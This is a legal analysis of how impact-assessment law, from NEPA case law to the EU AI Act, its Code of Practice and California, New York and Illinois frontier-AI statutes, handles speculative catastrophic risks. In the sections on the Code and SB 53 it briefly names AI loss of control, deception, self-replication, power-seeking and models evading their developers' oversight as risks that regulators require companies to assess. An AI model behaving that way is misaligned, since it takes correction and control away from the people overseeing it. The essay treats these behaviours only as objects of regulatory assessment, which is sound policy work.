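# Legal Standards for Speculative Catastrophic Risks in AI Impact Assessments

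## Impact assessments and the problem of unlikely catastrophes

An impact assessment is a written study of the harm an activity may cause, prepared before or during the activity so that decision-makers know the risks. The public can usually read it too. Governments have required these studies for roads, power stations and ports for more than fifty years, and some now require similar ones from companies that build AI systems. No study can cover every imaginable disaster, so whoever writes the rule must decide which unlikely catastrophes an assessment has to include.

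Much of the legal experience with that decision comes from American environmental law, where agencies, project opponents and judges have argued about it since the early 1970s.

### The American model

The U.S. Congress created the model in the *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970. Under the Act, a federal agency must write a "detailed statement", known as an environmental impact statement (EIS), before it takes any major action "significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Issuing a permit for a private project, such as a port, also counts if the agency has substantial control over the project and responsibility for it.

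The Act now requires an EIS to describe the reasonably foreseeable environmental effects of the proposal, the harm that the agency cannot avoid, a reasonable range of alternatives (including doing nothing) and any irreversible commitment of federal resources. The original text required a description of "the environmental impact of the proposed action". Congress added the words "reasonably foreseeable" in 2023, long after judges had begun to read a similar limit into the Act.

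Many actions never get a full EIS. An agency can exempt categories of action that normally have no significant effect. For other actions without a reasonably foreseeable significant effect, it writes a shorter study of at most 75 pages, called an environmental assessment. The agency also starts with an environmental assessment when it is unknown whether the effect will be significant, as would be the case for many speculative harms. When deciding which document to prepare, the agency need not commission new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice and its cost and duration are reasonable.

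The agency is responsible for the contents of an EIS, but the company that wants the permit may write it under the agency's supervision. The agency must then evaluate the document independently. The text may run to 150 pages, or 300 for a proposal of extraordinary complexity, not counting citations and appendices. The agency normally has two years to finish. Because of the page limit, each scenario (a described chain of events that leads from the activity to harm) included in the text leaves less room for others.

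In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court said that the main purposes of an EIS are to give detailed information to the agency before it commits itself, and to outsiders who may influence the decision or help carry it out. The case concerned a proposed ski resort on national forest land in Washington State. Most of the expected damage to air quality and to a herd of mule deer would have come from private building outside the forest, which state and local governments regulated and the Forest Service did not. The EIS gave those governments early warning of the damage.

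A forecast of serious harm has little legal effect under NEPA, which prohibits only "uninformed" action, not "unwise" action. The Supreme Court held that if the Forest Service had studied the matter properly, it could have approved the resort despite the loss of 15 percent, 50 percent or all of the herd. Other statutes may forbid such a result, and the Endangered Species Act sometimes does. The Court again treated NEPA as purely procedural in a May 2025 railway case, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, as the National Agricultural Law Center explains in *Supreme Court Clarifies Scope of NEPA Review*.

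The contents of the study still matter, because opponents who cannot attack a decision as unwise can sue over something the study left out, and a judge who agrees can send the agency back to write the missing part. Disputes about a project therefore tend to become disputes about the scope of its EIS. Agencies respond defensively, and in *Seven County* the justices complained that fear of litigation was leading them to spend ever more time on ever longer statements. The justices told lower courts to defer more to agencies' reasonable judgments instead of substituting their own.

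NEPA also created the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a small body within the Executive Office of the President. CEQ issued advisory guidelines from 1970 and, on President Carter's orders, binding regulations for the whole government in 1978. President Trump revoked Carter's order in January 2025. CEQ then concluded that it might have no authority to bind other agencies and removed its regulations the following month. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the removal final. Agencies now follow their own procedures, and CEQ advises them. *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* (2026), from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, describes CEQ's September 2025 guidance as nonbinding.

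The repealed regulations are still worth studying because CEQ tried two different approaches to unlikely catastrophes. A 1978 rule called for a worst-case analysis when important information was missing, and its 1986 replacement called for credible scientific evidence instead.

### Unlikely harms and doubtful ones

People often call a disaster "speculative" when they mean only that it is rare. The two ideas should be kept separate because a sensible rule may well treat them differently.

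In *Sierra Club v. Sigler* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered the risk that an oil tanker would lose its whole cargo. The Army Corps of Engineers had issued permits for a terminal in Galveston Bay, Texas, where supertankers of up to 320,000 deadweight tons would unload. The bay was a nursery for fish and migratory birds. All the parties agreed that a total cargo loss was possible and that the damage could be catastrophic. They could not say with confidence how likely it was or how far the harm would spread. But nobody doubted that tankers have accidents, that oil escapes from them, or that tides and currents carry it, and the Corps had data on the frequency of past spills. This is a low-probability risk because the mechanism is known and the likelihood is small, even if the exact figure is open to argument.

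A risk is speculative if its mechanism is doubtful or if there is no usable estimate of its likelihood. Some years ago, the risk of an AI system escaping human control fit this description. The case for it rested largely on theoretical argument, specialists disagreed about whether a system would ever behave that way, and there was no record of comparable accidents from which to estimate a frequency.

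*A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA* (Aagaard, 2012) gives two environmental examples of uncertainty. The core of a nuclear reactor could melt down but very probably will not, so the doubt is about whether a recognised kind of accident will happen. A herbicide may or may not cause cancer, and there the doubt is about whether the causal link exists at all, which no amount of data on how often foresters spray will settle.

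Aagaard also recalls the economist Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between risk, which can be measured, and uncertainty, which cannot. Knight's distinction is close to the one drawn here but not identical, because a mechanism can be beyond dispute even when its probability is hard to measure. The tanker is partly an example of this.

Confusing the two can lead to either of two mistakes. An official who dismisses the tanker accident as speculation ignores a well-understood event because it is rare. Something like this happened at Galveston, where the Corps argued that it need not analyse remote consequences and the trial judge called the analysis that the Sierra Club wanted guesswork. The opposite mistake is to describe a doubtful scenario as "low-probability", which suggests that somebody has calculated a probability. The classification can also change when an experiment or an accident establishes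 a mechanism that was previously supported only by argument, which is why the AI example above includes a date.

### Two ways to choose wrongly

A selection rule can let the assessor leave out the disaster that matters. The Galveston EIS, for example, modelled the movement of oil from an average spill over 24 hours. It used that model and existing literature on habitats to predict that "any spill" would have a minor effect on the bay as a whole. Even the trial judge, who upheld the EIS, noticed that such a limited model could not support such a broad conclusion. The EIS did not analyse the total loss of a supertanker's cargo, which opponents feared most.

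A rule can also go wrong by filling the study with conjecture. In 1981 CEQ published guidance on its worst-case rule with an example about a cooling-water plant that draws in young fish. As quoted by the Fifth Circuit, the guidance required the agency to disclose and consider the possible loss of the commercial or sport fishery if nobody knew how many fish the plant would take. Such plants do take in fish, but the disaster in this example is based on a missing number rather than on anything known about the fish population. An agency that reasoned this way from every gap in its knowledge would produce a long list of conjectured disasters. CEQ withdrew the guidance when it replaced the rule (Federal Register, 1986), and the Supreme Court later accepted CEQ's concern that the old approach overemphasised "highly speculative harms".

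A better-worded rule mostly can't remove both errors at once, because lowering the bar for inclusion reduces omissions but adds conjecture, and raising it does the reverse. Conjecture takes up pages, months and attention in every assessment, whether or not anything goes wrong. An omission has no visible effect until the disaster happens, and by then it may be too late to repair the damage. Aagaard points out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010 and the Fukushima reactor meltdowns of 2011 both involved risks that people had dismissed as improbable.

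That looks like a strong argument for a low bar, and some environmental lawyers drew that conclusion from the two accidents. Aagaard disagrees. He argues that it is often unclear which scenario is the worst, and that some scenarios must be too unlikely to deserve study. Agencies also tend to play down improbable harms while opponents concentrate on them, so a duty to analyse the worst case leads to disputes over which case that is, at the expense of planning for the range of things that might happen. The objection has force, though it applies more to choosing a single extreme scenario than to studying catastrophes in general. A decision-maker who has to read about thirty disasters in one assessment may also miss the one supported by good evidence.

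### The rule of reason

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave the courts' first general answer in *Scientists' Institute for Public Information, Inc. v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1973). The Commission, which then ran the government's civilian nuclear programme, was developing the liquid metal fast breeder reactor, a design that produces more nuclear fuel than it consumes. The Commission accepted that each large test plant needed an EIS but resisted writing one for the whole programme, arguing among other things that the effects were so remote that its staff would have to look into a crystal ball.

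Judge J. Skelly Wright, writing for the court, rejected the argument and set out the rule of reason. An agency need not foresee the unforeseeable, but it cannot refuse to write an EIS because the work involves some forecasting. The purpose of an EIS is to predict effects before they occur, which requires "reasonable forecasting and speculation." If the effects are unknown, the agency must say so. The forecast can also be rough. The court did not expect the Commission to describe reactors in the year 2000 as precisely as a highway agency describes next year's traffic.

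The court then used the Commission's own documents against it. The Commission had already published a cost-benefit analysis with projections to the year 2000 and beyond, and had used its forecasts to persuade Congress to fund the programme. The D.C. Circuit reasoned that if those forecasts were good enough for that purpose, parallel forecasts of the environmental damage would be good enough for an EIS. The Commission itself expected about 600,000 cubic feet of concentrated, highly radioactive waste by 2000. The court's reasoning is perhaps the most useful part of the opinion for anyone drafting a rule today, because it lets reviewers compare what an assessor declines to predict about harm with what the same assessor predicts about benefits, without having to agree on a probability.

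Timing was the harder question. If an agency writes too early in the research, it can offer only guesswork, and the court did not want impact statements modelled on Jules Verne or H. G. Wells: "NEPA requires predictions, but not prophecy". If the agency waits until the technology is commercially proven, its study will be accurate and useless, because the money will be spent and the alternatives gone. The D.C. Circuit told agencies to weigh four things:

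- how likely the technology is to succeed commercially, and how soon
- how much meaningful information already exists about its effects and about the alternatives
- how far the programme is making irreversible commitments and closing off options
- how severe the effects would be if the technology did succeed.

The agency makes this judgment first and should repeat it regularly, perhaps every year. Whenever it decides that the time has not come, it should give reasons, so that a court has something to review. *Application of NEPA to Long-Range Technology Development Programs* (1973), a comment in the *Environmental Law Reporter*, called the ruling a landmark because it extended NEPA beyond individual projects to the earliest stages of an agency's planning.

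The case gives less guidance on unlikely catastrophes, however, than its famous phrases suggest. The main harm in the opinion was radioactive waste, which the Commission expected its programme to produce even if all went well, so the judges did not have to decide how improbable an accident must be before an agency may ignore it, or how much evidence a disputed mechanism needs. Later decision-makers have used the rule of reason both to demand more analysis and to accept uncertain analysis. The Fifth Circuit quoted it at length when it required the Corps to analyse the lost supertanker. In the ski resort case, the magistrate who first heard the dispute relied on it to accept an admittedly uncertain discussion of off-site effects. The rule does not require agencies to prophesy or allow them to remain wilfully ignorant, but most disputes fall between these extremes.

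### The choices in a rule for AI

AI regulators face the same choice because AI law relies heavily on impact assessments, as Kaminski observes in *The Developing Law of AI*. Many of the gravest harms people fear from AI have little or no accident record, so without a standard for selecting scenarios, the assessor alone decides which to study.

Whoever drafts that standard has to answer these questions:

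- Which activities trigger an assessment, at what stage, and does the law name the catastrophes to study or leave the assessor to find them?
- What must the assessor do when important information is missing: describe the worst case, or only what is reasonably foreseeable?
- How much evidence must support a scenario, and whose methods count as scientific?
- Is there a probability below which the assessor may leave a scenario out?
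- How should the assessor choose under deep uncertainty, when nobody can give a reliable probability or list all the possible outcomes?
- Does the assessment cover harm that happens only because somebody else misuses, steals or attacks the system?
- Who reviews the assessor's choice of scenarios, and with how much deference?

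## What AI laws tell assessors to consider

The AI laws of late 2026 either name the disasters an assessor has to study or describe a kind of risk, usually as "reasonably foreseeable", and leave the assessor to find examples. The wording largely determines whether a company can leave out a scenario by calling it too speculative.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has the widest reach of these laws. One part covers high-risk systems. These are AI systems with sensitive uses, such as scoring loan applicants or controlling an electricity supply, and AI safety components of regulated products such as lifts. Another part covers general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots and software agents.

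*Article 9* places the main duty for high-risk systems on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. In the European Commission's text, consolidated to 27 July 2026, the provider must identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended. The provider must also estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse, and evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected once the system is on the market.

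Article 9 of the AI Act sets no minimum for deaths, damage or probability. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a terrible but rare accident is still a risk. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows this definition unchanged. Article 9 does require tests against "probabilistic thresholds" chosen in advance, but these are used to check whether the system performs its intended job, not to decide which unlikely disasters can be left out.

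The word "known" seems to cover accidents like the lost supertanker at Galveston. If engineers already understand how a control system fails, the provider can't easily call the failure unknown just because it is rare. A scenario with a doubtful mechanism has to qualify as "reasonably foreseeable" instead. The Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse but not reasonable foreseeability itself, and it sets no standard for the evidence behind a scenario. CEQ's 1986 foreseeability rule was an attempt to set one.

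Paragraph 3 further limits Article 9 to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through the system's design or development, or through adequate technical information. This is sensible for an ordinary product, since there is little point in asking a lift manufacturer to analyse earthquakes that no lift could survive. But read literally, it also excludes catastrophic risks that nobody knows how to reduce, which may be the ones a regulator most wants to hear about. A regulator could reply that leaving out a dangerous function is also a design choice, and that paragraph 5 requires the provider to judge the overall remaining risk acceptable. That is probably the better reading, though a provider could still argue for the literal one.

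The European Commission's *Article 27* requires a different study, a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is done by the deployer (the organisation that uses the system). The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and organisations that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Before first using the system, they must describe how and how often they will use it, which groups of people it may affect, the specific risks of harm "likely to have an impact" on those groups, how people will oversee it, and what they will do if the harm occurs. They must send the results to the national market surveillance authority.

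Few catastrophes would enter an Article 27 assessment, because "likely" is a stricter standard than "foreseeable" and the assessor considers named groups in one setting. The article also exempts systems that manage critical infrastructure, such as water, gas and electricity supplies, where a failure could do the most physical damage. Providers of those systems still have to comply with Article 9, but the organisation that runs the power grid does not have to write its own Article 27 assessment.

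Neither article applies yet. They were due to apply from August 2026 to systems that the Act classifies by their use, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027. They will apply to systems in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that the amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, a few days before the original deadline. A system already on the market when its date arrives is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities must make the high-risk systems they use comply by 2 August 2030.

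The Omnibus narrowed the scope of Article 9 without changing its wording. The Commission may now limit how the article applies to AI in regulated products if other EU product law gives equal protection. AI in machinery has moved out of the main regime, and the Commission must write separate requirements for it that reflect those in the AI Act. The changes to Article 27 are clerical. A deployer may cross-refer to its data protection impact assessment, and the template that the AI Office must produce will allow for this.

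### Systemic risk in general-purpose models

The Act treats the most capable general-purpose models separately because they have no single intended purpose to assess. It presumes that a model is in this group if training it took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Article 55, which Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)* reproduces, requires the provider to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" that may stem from the model's development, marketing or use.

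"Possible" looks like a very low bar. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) raises it again, because a risk has to pass three tests to count:

- It is specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on people's health and safety, on public security, on fundamental rights or on society in general.
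- It can spread at scale across the value chain, the series of companies that build on the model and sell the results.

The first test leaves out disasters that a much weaker model could cause just as easily, however many people might die. The second repeats the phrase from Article 9, again without a definition, but it can also be met if the impact comes from the model's reach, in which case a provider cannot dismiss the risk as unforeseeable. None of the tests contains a number, so a drafter cannot tell from the Act whether a scenario with 20 deaths is systemic.

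It is also unclear whether the Act covers disasters that happen before a model's release. Article 55 mentions risks from development, but Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, apart from testing in real-world conditions. The definition of a general-purpose model likewise excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before marketing them. These provisions are consistent if a provider must assess the risks from a model's development once it decides to sell the model. The Act is much harder to apply to a model that escapes control inside the company and never goes on sale.

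Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Omnibus changed neither it nor the definition of systemic risk. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, gained its enforcement powers a year later. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

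### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives companies instructions for complying with Article 55. Independent experts drafted it. Signing is voluntary and does not conclusively prove compliance. A company that neither signs the Code nor follows a European harmonised standard must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models.

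The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must identify:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for instance by making weapons much easier to acquire.
- **Loss of control:** humans lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
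- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps somebody to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of powerful decision-makers.

A signatory cannot drop one of these because it finds the mechanism unconvincing. The loss-of-control entry lists misalignment with human intent, deception, self-replication and power-seeking as possible causes. The drafters therefore decided that such mechanisms deserve study, although a signatory may still conclude that the probability is very small. But if the meaning of the list is unclear, signatories are to interpret it in good faith in light of the probability and severity of the harm and the Act's definition of systemic risk.

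The signatory must also search for other risks. It starts from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples include major accidents, damage to critical infrastructure, concentration of power and risks to animal welfare. The signatory then lists risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic", using literature, forecasts, expert interviews, accident records, and data on its own and similar models. It must take into account near misses and any relevant information from the AI Office or its scientific panel.

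Then the signatory examines the character of each risk. The Code repeats the essential tests of Article 3(65) and adds features that make a risk more serious: it grows with capability or reach, it can happen faster than anyone can respond, it sets off other risks, it is hard or impossible to reverse, or a few people can cause disproportionate damage. Irreversibility helps decide what to assess under the Code, whereas the D.C. Circuit listed it as a factor in deciding when to assess the breeder reactor.

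For each risk, the Code requires the signatory to write "appropriate" scenarios, in "appropriate" number and detail, in which the risk "might materialise". The signatory uses these scenarios to model the pathways to harm and estimate probability and severity, and must test the AI model at least as hard as the attackers in the scenarios would. It can skip outside evaluation of a new model that is as safe as an earlier one, but only if it does not reasonably foresee any materially different scenario for the new model. A signatory that writes few, vague scenarios therefore reduces its later duties, which is the weakest point in the design.

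Under the Code, the estimate may be a number, a label such as "moderate", or a matrix that combines "unlikely" with "high" impact. Nothing in the chapter allows a signatory to leave out a listed risk because its probability is below some threshold.

The evidence rules concern the quality of the study. Model evaluations must be valid and reproducible, risk modelling must use at least state-of-the-art methods, and signatories must include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. A recital, which guides interpretation but creates no separate duty, invokes the precautionary principle when scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment. Signatories should then extrapolate from current trends in adoption and research to identify risks. In contrast, CEQ required credible scientific evidence in 1986.

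The company assesses the risks itself. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from the Commission's digital department, DG CNECT, explains that the company must divide the work into four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Independent evaluators must also test the model unless an exception applies. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report containing its scenario modelling, risk estimates and reasons for finding the risks acceptable. The public sees at most a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

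The Omnibus removed the Commission's power under the old Article 56(6) to approve a code and give it general validity throughout the EU. The new version requires the Commission to assess whether the codes are adequate and to publish its assessment. The Code's four listed risks therefore bind companies that signed it, while other companies can defend a different selection under the looser wording of Article 55.

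### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and puts most of its duties on large ones, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Its central term, "catastrophic risk", is defined with numerical thresholds, which the European texts lack. The term means a "foreseeable and material risk" that the developer's work on a model, or its use or deployment, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.

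The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must do one of three things in it:

- provide expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This list is closed, and it omits mass manipulation of voters and damage that builds up over thousands of small incidents. If a criminal gang closely directs a model throughout a cyberattack on a power grid, the attack arguably falls outside the definition, although the European Code would cover it. SB 53 also excludes risks from information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form, and from lawful activity by the federal government.

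SB 53 requires the risk from every listed mechanism to be both "foreseeable" and "material", but it defines neither word. A developer could therefore accept that loss of control is on the list and still decide that its own model poses no material risk of it. The statute sets no evidence standard for that decision, though it does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

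SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework that explains how it sets and assesses the capability thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. When the developer deploys a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments, with redactions for matters such as trade secrets and security. SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about risks from internal use. The framework must cover these risks, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and the developer must send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The public does not receive these internal-use summaries.

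The legislature's 2025 version of New York's RAISE Act defined "critical harm" as 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with a definition that closely follows California's, including the lower threshold of 50 people, so a company that trains frontier models can use largely the same scenarios in both states. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California normally gives 15 days.

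Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

### Federal guidance and pre-emption

The federal government's impact assessments for AI cover only its own use. Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, applies to "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions that significantly affect rights or safety. Before using such a system, an agency must write an assessment of the system's purpose and expected benefit, the quality of the data, the potential effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, and the costs. Someone in the agency who did not develop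 the system must review it, and an official must sign to accept the risk.

The memorandum lists uses of AI that are presumed to be high-impact and therefore require an assessment, including the safety-critical functions of dams and electrical grids. It does not list disasters that the assessment must cover, so an agency that runs AI at a dam has to write an assessment but is not explicitly required to include a dam-failure scenario.

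The federal government could still override the state laws. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot override a state statute by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a valid federal rule made under one. California's law remains in force, and The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) that New York had opened registration for large developers.

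The table compares the tests in the European texts with those of California, New York and the federal government.

| Law or code | Harm threshold | Likelihood words | Evidence standard | Who assesses | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 9 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights; no figure | "known and the reasonably foreseeable" | None for choosing risks | Provider | Authorities, through the technical documentation |
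| EU AI Act, Article 27 (from December 2027) | Harm to identified groups; no figure | "likely" | None | Deployer | Market surveillance authority |
| EU AI Act, Articles 3(65) and 55 (since August 2025) | Significant impact on the EU market that can spread at scale; no figure | "possible"; "actual or reasonably foreseeable" | State-of-the-art model testing | Provider | AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice (2025, voluntary) | As Article 3(65), plus four listed risks | "could"; "might" | State-of-the-art methods; precaution where data are poor | Signatory, usually with outside evaluators | AI Office; public summary if necessary |
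| California SB 53 (since January 2026) | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | "foreseeable and material" | None, but a ban on materially false statements | Large frontier developer | Public; Office of Emergency Services for internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Closely follows California | Closely follows California | None for choosing risks | Large frontier developer | Public; state regulator |
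| US memorandum M-25-21 (April 2025) | Significant effect on rights or safety; no figure | "potential" | None for choosing scenarios | Federal agency | Agency reviewer and the official who accepts the risk |

### Listing scenarios or leaving the choice to the assessor

The best argument for listing scenarios in the law is that companies, which have the most to gain from leaving a scenario out, no longer decide whether to discuss it. A company selling a model has at least as much reason as Aagaard's agencies to play down improbable harms, but it has to discuss loss of control if the law lists it. A list also lets anyone who receives the assessment see whether an item is missing and compare how different companies treat the same risk.

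A list has this effect only if the assessor cannot then drop items from it. The Code requires companies to include its four risks at the identification stage and leaves probability for later, when they have to show their estimates. California puts "foreseeable and material" before its three mechanisms, so a developer can dismiss a listed disaster at the outset. A drafter who copies California's list should probably consider moving those adjectives, so that every listed scenario gets some analysis and the adjectives determine how much.

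Lists also go out of date. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Code's chairs and vice-chairs asked for regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. AI changes a lot in two years, and a legislature may take longer than that to update a list in a statute. Companies may also stop looking for risks once they reach the end of a closed list. Under SB 53, a developer that discovers a new route to mass casualties has no duty to assess it as a catastrophic risk if it does not fit one of the three mechanisms.

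Leaving the choice to the assessor avoids both problems and suits activities that differ widely. This was largely the approach under NEPA, because no legislator could have listed the disasters that might follow from every port, reactor and ski resort. Article 9 covers similarly varied systems. A lift controller and a program that ranks job applicants could cause almost none of the same accidents, so a single list for both would be either useless or enormous. The case for a list is much stronger for frontier models, which resemble one another much more. A few companies build them in similar ways for the same broad range of uses, and the same handful of catastrophes comes up for each.

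The Code's combination of a short compulsory list with an open search seems the best model for frontier AI, though the open search is hard to enforce as long as its main standard is "appropriate". The Code also requires forecasts that a reviewer could use against a company, as the D.C. Circuit used forecasts in the breeder reactor case. For each risk with capability tiers, signatories must estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached, and they must give their assumptions. They must also describe how future models may differ in capability from the current one. A company that predicts a model able to run its own research within a year would find it hard to argue that every scenario involving such a model is unforeseeable.

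## Requiring a worst case when information is missing

CEQ's 1978 worst-case rule required an agency to describe the worst that might happen before it went ahead if it lacked information important to its decision and had no practical way to get it. Most of the AI laws of 2026 instead depend on whether a risk is foreseeable, so the less a company knows about a danger, the easier it is to leave out.

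### The 1978 rule

The rule applied when an agency was evaluating significant adverse effects in an EIS and met gaps in the information or scientific uncertainty. In the text that the Federal Register (1985) reprints, the agency then had up to four things to do:

1. It always had to make clear that the information was missing or uncertain.
2. If the information was essential to a reasoned choice among the alternatives, and the overall cost of getting it was not exorbitant, the agency had to get it and include it. CEQ counted time as a cost as well as money.
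3. If the cost was exorbitant, or if the information was important to the decision and nobody knew how to get it, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the risk and severity of the possible harm.
4. If the agency still chose to proceed, it had to include a worst-case analysis and indicate "the probability or improbability of its occurrence".

CEQ added the words about improbability after commenters on the draft complained that the analysis would give too much prominence to remote disasters. In 1985, CEQ found nothing in the official record to explain why it had chosen a worst case as the remedy. It thought the requirement was meant to stop agencies from giving uncertain harms no weight.

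*The NEPA Worst Case Analysis Regulation* (Rosenbaum, 1984) points out an odd gap in the third step. Information that was merely important triggered a worst case if nobody could obtain it, but not if it could be obtained only at exorbitant cost. One appeals court suggested reading "essential" and "important" as a single test of significance, then told lower courts a few months later to keep them separate. A drafter can avoid the problem by using one word for both.

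A project that could cause a disaster did not always need a worst-case analysis. Rosenbaum gives the example of a proposed dam whose collapse would have been catastrophic. The agency already had enough data about a collapse to make a reasoned decision, so the ordinary EIS was sufficient. In contrast, a district court ordered a worst-case analysis for timber cutting in one ranger district in Oregon, where the Forest Service had assumed it could prevent landslides that destroy fish spawning grounds, although its earlier attempts had failed.

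The rule also did not help agencies find dangers, so a disaster nobody had thought of stayed out of the EIS. *Worst Case Analysis* (Masterman, 1989) explains that the rule applied once an agency had identified a significant effect but did not know how large or how likely it was.

In Question 20 of its *Forty Most Asked Questions Concerning CEQ's National Environmental Policy Act Regulations* (1981), the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ) told agencies to make reasonable projections from the available information and to cover a spectrum of events. The EIS had to describe more likely, less drastic events as well as the improbable catastrophe. Rosenbaum illustrates this with three related events that have a 1, 10 and 20 percent chance of happening. A reader can estimate the cases in between, but only if the events are related closely enough to belong on the same scale, such as a spill of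 one tank and a spill of a whole cargo. This wouldn't work for a spill and an earthquake.

### The supertanker at Galveston

The Fifth Circuit was the first appeals court to interpret the rule, in the Galveston Bay case. Tankers averaging 50,000 deadweight tons already made more than 2,000 trips a year through the bay. The new terminal would admit ships six times as large.

The Corps had estimated the probability of a spill and concluded that the project would not make a major spill more likely. The estimate left out the additional coal and grain ships that the deeper channel would attract, so it understated the risk of collision. The Corps modeled only the first 24 hours of a spill. The Sierra Club wanted it to model the loss of a supertanker's whole cargo for longer than that, which everybody agreed was beyond the state of the art.

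The Corps treated the limits of the science as a reason to stop its analysis, but the Fifth Circuit held that it had to continue because the rule applied precisely when no one could obtain important information. The trial judge had decided that the missing information was not essential. The appeals judges did not need to settle that question, since a total cargo loss was clearly important to a decision about an oil terminal.

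The court also rejected the Corps's argument about remote consequences, because the conditions that triggered the analysis did not mention remoteness. On the court's reading, an agency had to describe even a remote disaster in its study and indicate how improbable it was, and the official who made the decision could then give it less weight.

The trial judge had called the proposed analysis guesswork because the Sierra Club could not show how to make it accurate. The Fifth Circuit thought that requiring accuracy would make the rule meaningless, since an agency with accurate information would not need a worst case. The Sierra Club's evidence at trial suggested that the analysis could start where the 24-hour model ended and project further from what was known about the bay's tides and currents. The Fifth Circuit promised to review such projections less strictly than the rest of an EIS. In *CEQ's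 "Worst Case Analysis" Rule for EISs*, McChesney (1983) saw this less strict review as some relief for agencies.

The court kept two limits. First, there had to be "a base of information" from which to project, and the Galveston record contained one. Second, the judges added in a footnote that the Corps need not consider "phantasmagoria" that lacked a firm basis in evidence, or disasters that the project would not make significantly more likely. The second limit tends to get less attention, but it is at least as useful to a drafter because it excludes many frightening scenarios without requiring anyone to decide how probable they are.

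The ruling did not stop the terminal. After rewriting the EIS, the Corps was free to issue the same permits.

### Herbicides and cancer

The cases from Oregon's forests were harder than Galveston, where nobody doubted that spilled oil kills fish. Every year the Bureau of Land Management (BLM) sprayed forest land near Medford to kill plants that competed with timber. Its EIS for ten years of spraying covered 14 herbicides but discussed the human health effects of only one, Silvex. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later suspended Silvex, and BLM went on using the others. One of BLM's own experts admitted that scientists were uncertain whether another herbicide, 2,4-D, caused cancer.

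BLM argued that it did not have to analyse a worst case unless that case was probable. The Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from the western states, disagreed in *Southern Oregon Citizens Against Toxic Sprays, Inc. v. Clark* (1983). It recognised that the uncertainty differed from that at Galveston, where the catastrophe was known to be unlikely and the doubt concerned its effects. In Oregon, nobody could say how likely the spraying was to cause any harm at all. The court applied the worst-case rule anyway, because a safe dose might be very low or might not exist. It also rejected BLM's argument that the EPA's registration of the chemicals had settled the matter.

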